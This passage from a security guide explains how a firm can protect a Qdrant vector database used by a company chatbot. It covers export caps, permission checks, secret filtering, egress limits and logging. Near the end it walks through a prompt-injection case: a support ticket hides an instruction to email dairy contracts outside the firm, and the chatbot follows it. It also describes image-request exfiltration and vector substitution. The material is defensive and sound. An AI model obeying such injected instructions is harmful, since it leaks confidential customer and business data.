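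| Limits on outgoing connections | The chatbot sending a contract to an unknown address | Approved services that forward data |
| Logs of reads | Nothing directly, but someone can notice copying | Files copied outside the database |

The first control takes the least work and deals with the most common failure. The firm should set it up even for ports that only other servers use, and test each port from another machine. TechTarget's *CISO's guide to vector database security* recommends giving backups, management tools and extra copies of the database the same protection as the main server.

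Credentials don't help if the software checks them badly. Cyborg's *Tenant Isolation Keeps Breaking in Vector Databases* proposes encrypting each tenant's vectors with a key kept outside the database, so that a failed check returns only unreadable data. Cyborg sells a database that works this way. Encryption of this kind would have limited the damage from Chroma's tenant flaws, but it doesn't help when an attacker tricks the application that holds the key.

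Brenna separates search from export by putting a small program in front of Qdrant that returns at most ten passages per question. Only the backup job gets a key for exporting. By the earlier estimate, seeing 90% of the collection would take about 9,200 random searches, or 46 days if the program allows each employee 200 questions a day. Someone who wants only the dairy contracts would need a few minutes, so the next control matters more.

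To check permissions, the program takes the employee's identity from the company login and adds the permitted groups to each search. The language model must not supply the groups, because an injected instruction could change them. The groups stored with the passages must also be current. If Brenna restricts a contract on Monday but updates the collection only on Sundays, the chatbot will show it to the wrong people for six days. Permission changes should therefore reach the database immediately, even if new documents can wait.

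Removing secrets is the least reliable of the seven controls. A filter can easily find a cloud key that starts with a fixed prefix, but it may miss a customer's message such as "the login is still my dog's name and the year we opened". If the tickets contain 200 passwords and the filter catches 95%, ten remain, and one search for login details may find most of them. UpGuard mentions a leak of personal information that began when someone fed real support tickets to a chatbot built with LlamaIndex. Brenna might do better to index only the technician's written solution, not the customer's messages.

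The limits on outgoing connections have to cover every way that data can leave. If the chatbot can send email only to Brenna's staff but its answers can load images from any website, an attacker can get data out through the image requests, as in EchoLeak.

The firm should log who made each query, which records the database returned and how many. It should send the logs to a system the chatbot can't change and keep them for longer than Qdrant does, which usually retains seven files. Logging record IDs instead of passages avoids creating another copy of the contracts, which was FINOS's concern about prompt records.

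The controls work best together. For example, a customer might send a support ticket with a hidden instruction to email all dairy contracts to an outside address. When a sales manager later asks about dairy customers, the chatbot retrieves the ticket and follows the instruction. Its search returns at most ten passages, all of which the manager is already allowed to read. The email fails because the address is outside the firm, and the log shows an unusual search. Invicti quotes OWASP's advice for such cases: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." The attack could still partly succeed if the ticket also contained a false phone number and the manager called it.

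None of these controls checks whether a stored vector belongs to its text. *VectorSmuggle* argues that vector databases control who can connect and what they may do, but treat vectors as numbers with no meaning to verify. A program with a valid write key could therefore store the vector of one passage beside the text of another, and Qdrant would accept it. Brenna can test for this by re-embedding a random sample of passages with the same model and comparing the results with the stored vectors. If 1% of the vectors were wrong, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.
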